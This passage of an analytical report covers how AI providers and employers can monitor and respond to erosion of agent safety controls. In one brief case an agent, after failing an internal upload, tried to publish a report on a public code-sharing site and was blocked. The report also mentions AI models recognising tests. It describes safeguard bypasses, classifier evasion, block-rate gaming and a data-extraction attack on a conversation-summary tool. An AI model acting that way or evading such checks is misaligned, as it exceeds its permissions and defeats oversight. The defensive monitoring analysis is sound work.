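A classifier's block rate depends on how many dangerous actions the agent attempts, how many of them the classifier catches, and how many harmless actions it blocks by mistake. The rate is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic suggested when it noted that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block and called this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's March tests, and checks 26 harmless actions in an average session, about 10% of sessions (1 − 0.996^26) would include at least one block even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous.

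An employer would learn more about the value of auto mode's classifier from reading a small sample of the actions it blocked than from the overall block rate. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

Successful appeals can reveal false positives, but only among the blocks that users contested. If the number of appeals falls, the classifier may have improved, or users may have given up and gone elsewhere. A provider can avoid this bias by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of all blocks.

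The number of misses found later depends on how hard anyone looks. Suppose that a team reviews 1,000 approved actions in March and finds four that the classifier should have blocked. In April it reviews 200 and finds one. The count has fallen by 75%, but the rate has risen from 0.4% to 0.5%. (With so few misses, even that rise means little.)

Claude Code also logs each time it condenses a long conversation, which could help explain why the classifier missed something the user had forbidden.

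### Incidents and user reports

Incidents are the best evidence that a failure mattered, but they are usually the last signal to arrive. Incident counts have to account for severity, or a hundred overwritten scratch files will look worse than one leaked product. Anthropic's scale for its flagged sessions scored an overwritten scratch file 0 and the leak of a company's entire source code 10. If people reported more trivial problems, an employer that tracked only the average score could see it improve in the same month as a disaster.

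Severe incidents are also too rare to keep people's trust at the right level. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence supports. The gap widens every day through routine successes, and the failure that would correct it may not come for years.

User reports can arrive sooner but come from an unrepresentative group. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people would ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Another complained that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. A rise in reports may therefore follow a news story or a more convenient reporting button.

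### Seeded tests

Most of these signals are limited because nobody knows the right answer for each prompt. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of such reference data as a barrier to monitoring deployed systems. Seeded tests have known right answers, as the swapped command did in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

Far fewer seeded tests than ordinary prompts are needed to detect a decline in attention. Suppose that an employer wants to know whether its developers' catch rate falls from 17% early in a session to 5% later on, as the testers' did. The number of tests needed in each group is

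n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.11 × 0.89) + 0.84 × √(0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95))² ÷ (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 105.

Here 0.11 is the average of the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the rates are really the same, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. About 210 tests would therefore be enough. Smaller falls take many more tests to detect, and a fall from 17% to 12% would need roughly 780 in each group.

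The calculation assumes that results are independent, which is reasonable if each developer gets one test. Testing one person five times provides less information than testing five people once each. If each developer got five tests and the correlation between one person's results was 0.2, the employer would need about 1.8 times as many tests, or 190 in each group.

The employer should choose at random whether a test comes early or late in a session, and compare only sessions long enough for either, so that fast approvers aren't overrepresented among the late tests. It should also include some unusual but harmless commands to identify developers who refuse anything unfamiliar.

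### Testing people without their knowledge

Seeded tests deceive people at work, even if only for a few seconds. An employer can reduce the problem by telling staff that tests will occur without saying when, and by revealing each one as soon as the person has answered. It can also publish results by team and keep individual scores out of performance reviews. Punishing people for failed tests would encourage them to hide real mistakes, and it would be unfair if the employer had given them more prompts than anyone could read.

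A provider that inserted tests into customers' sessions would need clearer consent, because customers haven't agreed to be tested and are paying for the time the tests take. The anger over Fable 5's hidden safeguard suggests that customers might also be angry if they found out about the tests later. A provider could offer the tests as a feature that employers choose to turn on.

Telling people about the tests may make them more careful for a while, so the first results will probably overstate how careful they usually are. Immediate feedback has the same effect, but it also gives people experience of failure, which real incidents happen too rarely to provide. An employer that wants both training and measurement could tell some developers their results immediately and others at the end of the week.

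Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If 20% of them recognise and refuse every seeded command, while the rest catch only 5%, the measured catch rate will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%. The employer would think attention had improved from 17% when it had fallen sharply. AI models that recognise tests create a similar problem for their developers.

An employer can check whether people have learned to recognize the test commands by continually adding new ones and comparing catch rates on new and old. If people do much better on the old ones, they have probably learned the test. Too many tests could also keep real attacks from being reported, because a developer who refused one might assume it was another test. In the invented company with 150 developers, one dangerous prompt in 5,000 would mean about 60 dangerous prompts in a month of 20 working days. If the company added 210 tests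 that month, more than three quarters of the dangerous-looking prompts would be fake.

Automatic review is easier to test than human review, because a classifier doesn't get tired and testing it doesn't require deceiving anyone. A provider can run thousands of recorded dangerous actions through the classifier after every update. The provider should withhold some of these actions from the people who train the classifier, as Apollo Research did when it retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

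### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Users' conversations sometimes show why they are loosening a control, which a settings log can't. Having staff read those conversations would invade users' privacy, and there are far too many to read. Anthropic gave both reasons for building Clio, a tool that uses AI models to summarise how people use Claude. The paper *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, introduced the method, and other companies have since built similar systems.

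*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes the system's main steps. A small model reads each conversation and writes a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out personal details. Software then groups descriptions with similar meanings and discards groups that contain too few conversations or users. A larger model gives each remaining group a title and a two-sentence summary. Finally, another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more is acceptable.

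A provider could use this method to notice, for example, that more users are asking how to stop an agent from requesting permission, and so learn that the permission prompts were causing trouble without identifying anyone. But Anthropic says that Clio looks only at broad patterns, never at the behaviour of a particular person or customer. An employer couldn't use it to find out which developer needs help, and Rao and colleagues note that it can't definitively establish what a user intended.

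The privacy protections also hide rare events. If Clio discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, a sample of 250,000 could not reveal anything that occurred in fewer than one in 5,000 conversations. A new jailbreak would probably be much rarer than that in its first week. Clio is therefore better at detecting widespread erosion than the start of an attack.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research institutions run studies with the tool, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic used about 250,000 conversations from its Claude.ai chat service for each of the studies by Stanford and Oxford. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude Code. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release, to compare the two periods. A provider could use the same design to check whether a new default changes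 how people use a control.

The protections are also less secure than they may appear. In tests on a local copy of Clio, Annamalai and colleagues inserted conversations that made the system reveal details from a target's chat. When they already knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats. The chats were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's data has leaked, and a real attacker might have to insert a very large number of conversations. Anthropic's outside auditors had been unable to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't consider attackers who could insert conversations.

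*Urania* (2025) proposes a stronger protection, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. The method builds its summaries from keywords that several conversations share. A provider that adopted it would gain a formal privacy guarantee but probably find rare bypasses even harder to see.

### Blind spots

Claude Code deletes session transcripts from a user's machine after 30 days by default, so an employer that discovers a problem in June may be unable to check how people were working in January. Keeping daily totals of mode changes and rejections would preserve the trend without storing anyone's conversations, and would take little space.

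When a company uses Claude through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, its Claude Code records don't include a Claude account. Unless the company adds its own identifiers, the only ones it sees are a random number for each installation and another for each session. The model's developer may see even less, because the company is the cloud provider's customer.

Much of the published research also leaves out business use. Anthropic's pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, who are the most likely to connect agents to live business systems. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, although the company has a separate page on organisations. Providers could therefore infer little about a bank's use from a finding that individual users rarely loosen a control.

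When employees use personal accounts for work, their employer can't see the activity. The provider can, but it may look like an ordinary customer asking about a document. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may see nothing. A participant in NIST's workshops called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The deployer can still keep its own logs, but a malicious deployer has no reason to.

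### Gaps that practitioners reported

NIST's findings on monitoring help explain why so many of these signals go unused. Rao and colleagues held their three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They started with 23 papers, expanded the set to 87 by following citations and participants' suggestions, and sorted the papers' findings and participants' comments by theme.

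Human factors had the longest list of gaps. Practitioners lacked evidence on who users are, what they intend and how their behaviour changes as they use a system. They also thought companies were making too little use of telemetry they already had. For example, a company may store approval times to diagnose slow software but never use them to check whether anyone is reading the prompts.

Participants said that many organisations weren't checking for violations of their terms of service, including the use of modified models to generate child sexual abuse material. Developers also publish little about how they respond to violations. If a provider doesn't count violations or report its responses, outsiders can't tell whether a year with few known violations reflects good behaviour or a lack of enforcement.

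The workshops are better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how common each gap is. The organisers invited participants to the two smaller workshops for their expertise, and the report supports its point about telemetry with one quoted remark. The discussions also took place more than a year before auto mode became the default in Claude Code. Some participants didn't know what their organisation would do if monitoring found an anomaly, so better data alone might not have helped them.

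### When a low block rate becomes a target

Participants also named Goodhart's law as an obstacle. A low block rate can indicate a healthy system, because a classifier makes fewer mistakes when it has good information about a company's work. But once managers reward a low rate, people can find ways to lower it that make the system less safe.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 auto mode sessions a week and the classifier blocks something in 100 of them, a rate of 10%. Managers promise the engineering department a bonus if it gets the rate below 5%. The developers who meet the most blocks then switch to bypass mode. They account for 150 sessions a week, of which 60 used to include a block. Auto mode now covers 850 sessions and blocks something in 40, a rate of 4.7%. The department earns its bonus, but the classifier works exactly as before and no longer checks the sessions where blocks were most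 common.

Dividing by all 1,000 sessions would make the rate look even better, at 4%, so the managers would also have to look at the share of sessions in bypass mode. That would expose this workaround but not all others. If the department had persuaded an administrator to trust more outside destinations, the bypass share would stay the same, and only seeded tests of the classifier would be likely to reveal the loss of protection.

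A catch rate can also become a target if the people it rewards write the tests and make them easy, so someone without a stake in the result should write them. Participants raised a related problem, the streetlight effect, in which people search where data is plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. Block rates and approval rates are easy to collect, which may be why companies readily publish them.

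The table pairs each signal with a check that would help to rule out another explanation.

| Signal | Failure it can reveal | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions in bypass mode | Users have turned off the prompts | Whether the sessions ran in isolated containers |
| Breadth of allow rules | Risky actions skip review while prompts stay on | The actions that the rules let through |
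| Missing telemetry | Someone has turned off the monitoring | The number of active users |
| Overall approval rate | Very little by itself | Catch rate in seeded tests |
| Time taken to approve risky commands | Users approve without reading | The same person's time on routine commands |
| Faster approvals late in a session | Approval fatigue | Early answers to the same type of prompt |
| Rephrasing after a refusal | Attempted bypass, or a false positive | The whole sequence of requests |
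| Switch to another model or account | Work has moved outside the control | Automatic fallbacks, prices and finished projects |
| Block rate | A classifier that blocks too much or too little | A sample of blocks and the share of sessions in bypass mode |
| Successful appeals | False positives that may drive users away | A random sample of all blocks |
| Misses per action reviewed | Dangerous actions get past the classifier | How many actions people reviewed, and of what kind |
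| Catch rate in seeded tests | Reviewers or classifiers miss known dangers | Results on new tests and on harmless commands |
| Groups of similar conversations | A workaround is spreading | Which customers the sample leaves out |
| Incidents by severity | Harm got past every layer | The number of sessions and the effort spent looking |

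## How providers can respond after release

A monitoring signal is useful only if the provider acts on it. Choosing responses in advance helps, as does starting with those that burden users least. Much erosion comes from honest users, so the provider should first remove their reason to weaken the control. It can then limit who can loosen the control, look for remaining failures, and contain any that get through. During an active attack, the provider should start by containing the failures.

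### Removing the reason to bypass

People have less reason to switch off a control that wastes less of their time. Anthropic's sandbox and auto mode both reduce the number of prompts, and Vorwerck's interviews suggest that customers wanted fewer prompts badly enough to build their own tools. Before auto mode existed, engineers at Nuro hated answering prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions altogether. The engineer at Nuro therefore wrote a tool that passed each pending action to a small model. The tool approved the routine 90% and sent the rest to a person through Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out. An engineer at Gusto chose auto mode because he or she wanted the speed of bypass mode without the exposure to prompt injection.

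Both stories come from a promotional post. Better evidence would be a fall in the share of sessions that run in bypass mode outside an isolated container. Anthropic's 25% figure covers all bypass sessions and dates from the month auto mode became the default, so a later count could show whether people switched to it.

The remaining prompts also have to be clear. Zhong and colleagues found prompts that didn't give users enough information to judge the command. Showing fewer prompts wouldn't fix that. A request to delete files could list the files, and a request to run a setup script could show what the script does. But longer prompts take longer to read, so a provider should save the detail for actions that are hard to undo. It could also ask users to state their limits before a risky task, since stated limits greatly improved the automatic reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested.

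Making classifiers more accurate requires more resources than the other remedies, because it takes skilled staff away from other work. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams.

### Limiting who can loosen a control

Some users will want to loosen even a convenient control, and their employer can decide who is allowed to. Administrators can forbid bypass mode and add deny rules for actions that nobody should need. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, so stopping them doesn't depend on the classifier. Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a company gateway that inspects prompts and restricts the tools. An employee can't weaken that gateway by changing a setting on a laptop.

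Tight settings make it harder to do unusual but legitimate work. If administrators take a week to approve an exception, employees may move the work to a personal account, where the employer has no controls.

Providers have a similar problem with professionals whose ordinary work looks like an attack. In its July 2026 rules for Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories.

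| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
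| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, teaching | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A better classifier can't fully solve the problem of high-risk dual use, because a security consultant and a criminal may send exactly the same request. The difference is who they are and whether the owner of the target system has agreed. Under verified access, the provider gets this information by checking a person or organisation in advance, then gives them a version of the AI system with looser safeguards.

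Anthropic does this with Mythos, which shares its underlying model with Fable. On 26 June, after that month's suspension, the US government approved a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic then had to negotiate access for its other partners, including those abroad. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, introduced in February 2026, also relies on verification. Individuals can confirm their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a team.

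Verification can reduce the pressure to loosen safeguards for everyone, because the professionals with the strongest complaints can get looser safeguards for themselves. But knowing who someone is doesn't establish what they intend. A verified employee may turn malicious, or an attacker may steal the account, and either would then face weaker classifiers than an ordinary user. Verified accounts therefore need closer monitoring. The checks also favour large companies over freelancers and students, who may find it harder to prove what they do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often verified users misuse their access, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the screening works.

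### Finding failures early

Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. A provider would much rather learn of such a technique from researchers than from a criminal. After the model's return, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where companies collect reports of security flaws and often pay bounties for them. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

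A bounty pays outsiders to report a bypass instead of selling or publishing it. It costs little compared with a serious attack, but the provider also has to pay people to sort through duplicate and trivial reports. Bounties are poorly suited to finding erosion because they don't reward reports of everyday habits, such as colleagues no longer reading safety prompts.

The number of reports doesn't show how many bypasses remain. A provider can get a rough estimate by having two teams search independently and seeing how much their findings overlap. Suppose one team finds 20 techniques, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's techniques. If it also found a quarter of all techniques, there are 60 in total. The teams have found 30 different techniques between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both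 teams tend to find the easy ones.

Outside testers can examine more than bounty hunters can if the provider gives them access. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since brought in staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with this access could examine failures that the company hasn't published, but their independence depends on whether they can publish what they find.

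### Containing a failure

A provider that confirms a serious bypass can retrain its classifier, send risky requests to a weaker model, restrict accounts, restore an earlier version or withdraw the system. These responses differ in how quickly they work and how many honest users they affect.

Retraining is precise but slow. The classifier that blocked Amazon's technique took about two weeks to produce, and it mistakenly blocked routine coding more often. A provider also has to test whether the new version stops variations on the technique. A fix can be widely installed before anyone has established that it works, as happened when Tesla's recall update reached almost every car.

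A provider can widen the range of requests that fall back to a weaker model, and the change takes effect immediately. Most users still get a useful answer, but outsiders find it harder to assess the stronger model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On a test called ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

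Suspending or restricting an account can stop a known attacker within minutes, but automatic suspensions can affect far more honest users than attackers. If 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to attackers, a detector that flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the others would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users. About 92% of automatic suspensions would then be mistakes. A provider could instead move flagged accounts to a weaker model while a person reviews them, and suspend immediately only when the evidence is strong or the possible harm is severe. Banned attackers can open new accounts, so the provider also needs to fix the weakness they exploited.

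Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, helps when an update caused the failure, but not when the earlier version has the same weakness. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back an update that had made ChatGPT flattering, and lost the update's improvements. Suspending the whole system stops all misuse through the provider's own service, but it also cuts off every customer, including defenders who use the system to find and fix flaws.

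### Grading a jailbreak

After the dispute over Amazon's bypass, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
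| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort a working attack takes | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

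The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents several times more danger than the level below it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

Reviewers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if an attacker could combine the technique with another unsolved bypass. This rule suits a company under commercial pressure, because a manager can't argue a high score down to avoid an expensive response. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

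Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would score CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

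This is a reasonable way to decide where to send engineers first, but over time it could lower standards across the industry. The comparison includes other companies' models, so each new release with weak safeguards reduces the capability gain from jailbreaking any similar model. If five providers released models with weak safeguards around the same dangerous ability, each could correctly report that jailbreaking its own model added nothing to what the other four offered. The industry's standard would then loosen, as NASA's did for the O-rings. Providers could guard against this by also recording what the jailbroken model could do, regardless of what other models offer.

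The provider also grades its own failures. The floor prevents a late downgrade, but a provider that wants a low grade can still score itself leniently on each axis, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain from Amazon's bypass was close to zero, so a grade on this scale would probably support Anthropic's side of the dispute. Ball (2026) makes the wider complaint about Anthropic's safety reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quoting Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

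The provider has some reason to grade jailbreaks itself, because it knows its systems best and has to act before an outside panel could meet. It could grade each jailbreak first, then have CAISI or the person who reported it score it separately. Publishing both sets of scores would show whether the provider's grades were consistently lower. The scale would still cover only cyber jailbreaks, so it can't be used to score a control that thousands of honest users have switched off.

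### The pause on new releases

A provider can also delay its next model until its safeguards are ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson). The pause is to last until those classifiers improve. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

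News reports often combined this pause with a separate decision to delay training. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Neither decision withdrew the models that customers already used.

The release pause reverses Anthropic's June decision to launch Fable 5 without waiting for more precise classifiers. Anthropic loses sales by waiting, but it avoids releasing a product with safety controls that customers will immediately press it to loosen.

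Commercial pressure had also grown. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei calls the danger of a commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission.

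*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the pause was announced. This isn't good evidence that pausing a release costs a company little, because Amodei announced several things at once, rumours about an encryption breakthrough had circulated over the weekend, and investors may have expected a short delay.

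The pause is some evidence that Anthropic will delay sales for the sake of its safeguards, because a company concerned only with sales would have little reason to hold back a finished model. But outsiders can't tell whether the company will hold to its standard, because Amodei didn't publish the catch rate that the classifiers had fallen short of or the rate they must reach before releases resume. Anthropic also published no catch rates for its biology update. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

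Amodei wants legislation that would make such decisions less voluntary. One of his proposals would bar companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Every competitor would then face the same delay, so a cautious company would lose fewer customers by waiting.

### What the law requires

Existing legal duties cover serious incidents much better than gradual erosion. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act and apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. A general coding agent is not usually classed as high-risk.

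Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to stay accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system becomes dangerous, deployers must stop using it and tell the provider.

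Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan. This duty is the most likely to reveal erosion, provided the plan measures how people treat the controls. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If a team spent a year approving prompts without reading them, the provider wouldn't have to report it until serious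 harm followed.

The omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which apply from 2 August 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. But the omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether the two articles will bind anyone in practice before December 2027. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2027. Most high-risk systems on the market before the new dates will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, and a provider could argue that lowering a classifier threshold isn't such a change.

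A narrower rule in the Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a general-purpose system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. The regulation's introductory text specifically mentions people circumventing the safeguards. A provider that knew about a working bypass and ignored it could therefore break the law even without a separate serious incident.

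The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the omnibus left them unchanged. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and Klarvo, which publishes a timeline of the Act, counts 26 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to monitoring models after release and revisiting their risk assessments when circumstances change. This could help them notice when a classifier that guards against severe risks has eroded, but the chapter is less likely to cover a developer's allow rules.

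California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This would expose a company that formally lowered its standards, but not one whose controls weakened while the framework stayed the same.

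President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 imposes less. It sets up a clearinghouse where federal agencies can share information about software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the order should have made testing mandatory for cyber, biological and other severe risks. Anthropic's promises to give the government early access to models and tell it about significant jailbreaks are voluntary.

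| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Could it catch gradual erosion? | Does it cover serious incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the system becomes less robust | Only indirectly |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if deployers monitor their own overseers | Yes, deployers must report them |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Formally applies, with doubtful effect until December 2027 | Yes, if the plan measures it | It supplies the data |
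| AI Act, Article 73 | Formally applies, with doubtful effect until December 2027 | No | Yes |
| AI Act, ban on abusive sexual images | In force since 2 December 2026 | Yes, for this material only | Yes, for this material only |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary, but supports binding duties | Partly, for severe risks | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if the published framework changes | Yes |
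| US executive order of 2 June | In force, without mandatory testing | No | It helps agencies share vulnerabilities |

### A worked response plan

A provider that waits for a serious incident will usually act too late, so its plan has to start from an earlier signal. It first needs a list of the failures it expects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

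The following plan covers one such failure, in which a coding agent's automatic reviewer starts to miss more dangerous commands. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Decision made before release |
|---|---|
| Signal | Misses among 1,000 dangerous commands that the provider replays through the reviewer every week |
| Normal level | 50 misses, or 5% |
| Threshold | 65 misses in any week |
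| Owner | The head of safeguards, whose pay doesn't depend on sales or block rates |
| First action | Within 24 hours, run the launch version of the reviewer on the same commands |
| Later action | Roll back or tighten the reviewer, depending on that comparison |
| Closing the alarm | An evaluator outside the team confirms that the miss rate is back to 5% |

The people who train the reviewer never see the test commands. The provider replaces half of the commands each week so that the test covers new kinds of attack.

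The threshold balances false alarms against delay. If the true miss rate stays at 5%, chance alone will produce 65 or more misses in about 2% of weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 8%, the test has about a 96% chance of detecting the change in the first week. A smaller rise is harder to detect. At a true rate of 6%, the chance is about 27% a week, or roughly 70% over four weeks. The provider should always compare the results with the 5% it measured at launch, because the previous month's average would rise as the reviewer got worse and could hide the decline.

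Suppose the reviewer misses 71 commands in the ninth week. The owner runs the launch version on the same 1,000 commands, and it misses 52. The current version missed 25 commands that the launch version caught, and caught only six that the launch version missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand trials. An update has probably weakened the reviewer, so the owner restores the launch version that day. If the update had reduced mistaken blocks, users will now see more of them, and the provider should tell them why.

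If the launch version had also missed about 70, a rollback would not help. The more likely explanation would be that the new test commands were harder, perhaps because attackers had found a method that neither version recognised. The owner would then look for what the missed commands had in common, make the agent ask the user before running commands of that kind, and start retraining. The extra prompts would bring back some approval fatigue, so the plan should set a date for removing them.

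The plan would miss a developer who had moved to bypass mode, because those commands never reach the reviewer. The provider therefore needs a second threshold, such as a rise of five percentage points since launch in the share of sessions that run in bypass mode outside a container. The product team should own this threshold and, when it is crossed, should first find out which prompts those users were trying to avoid.
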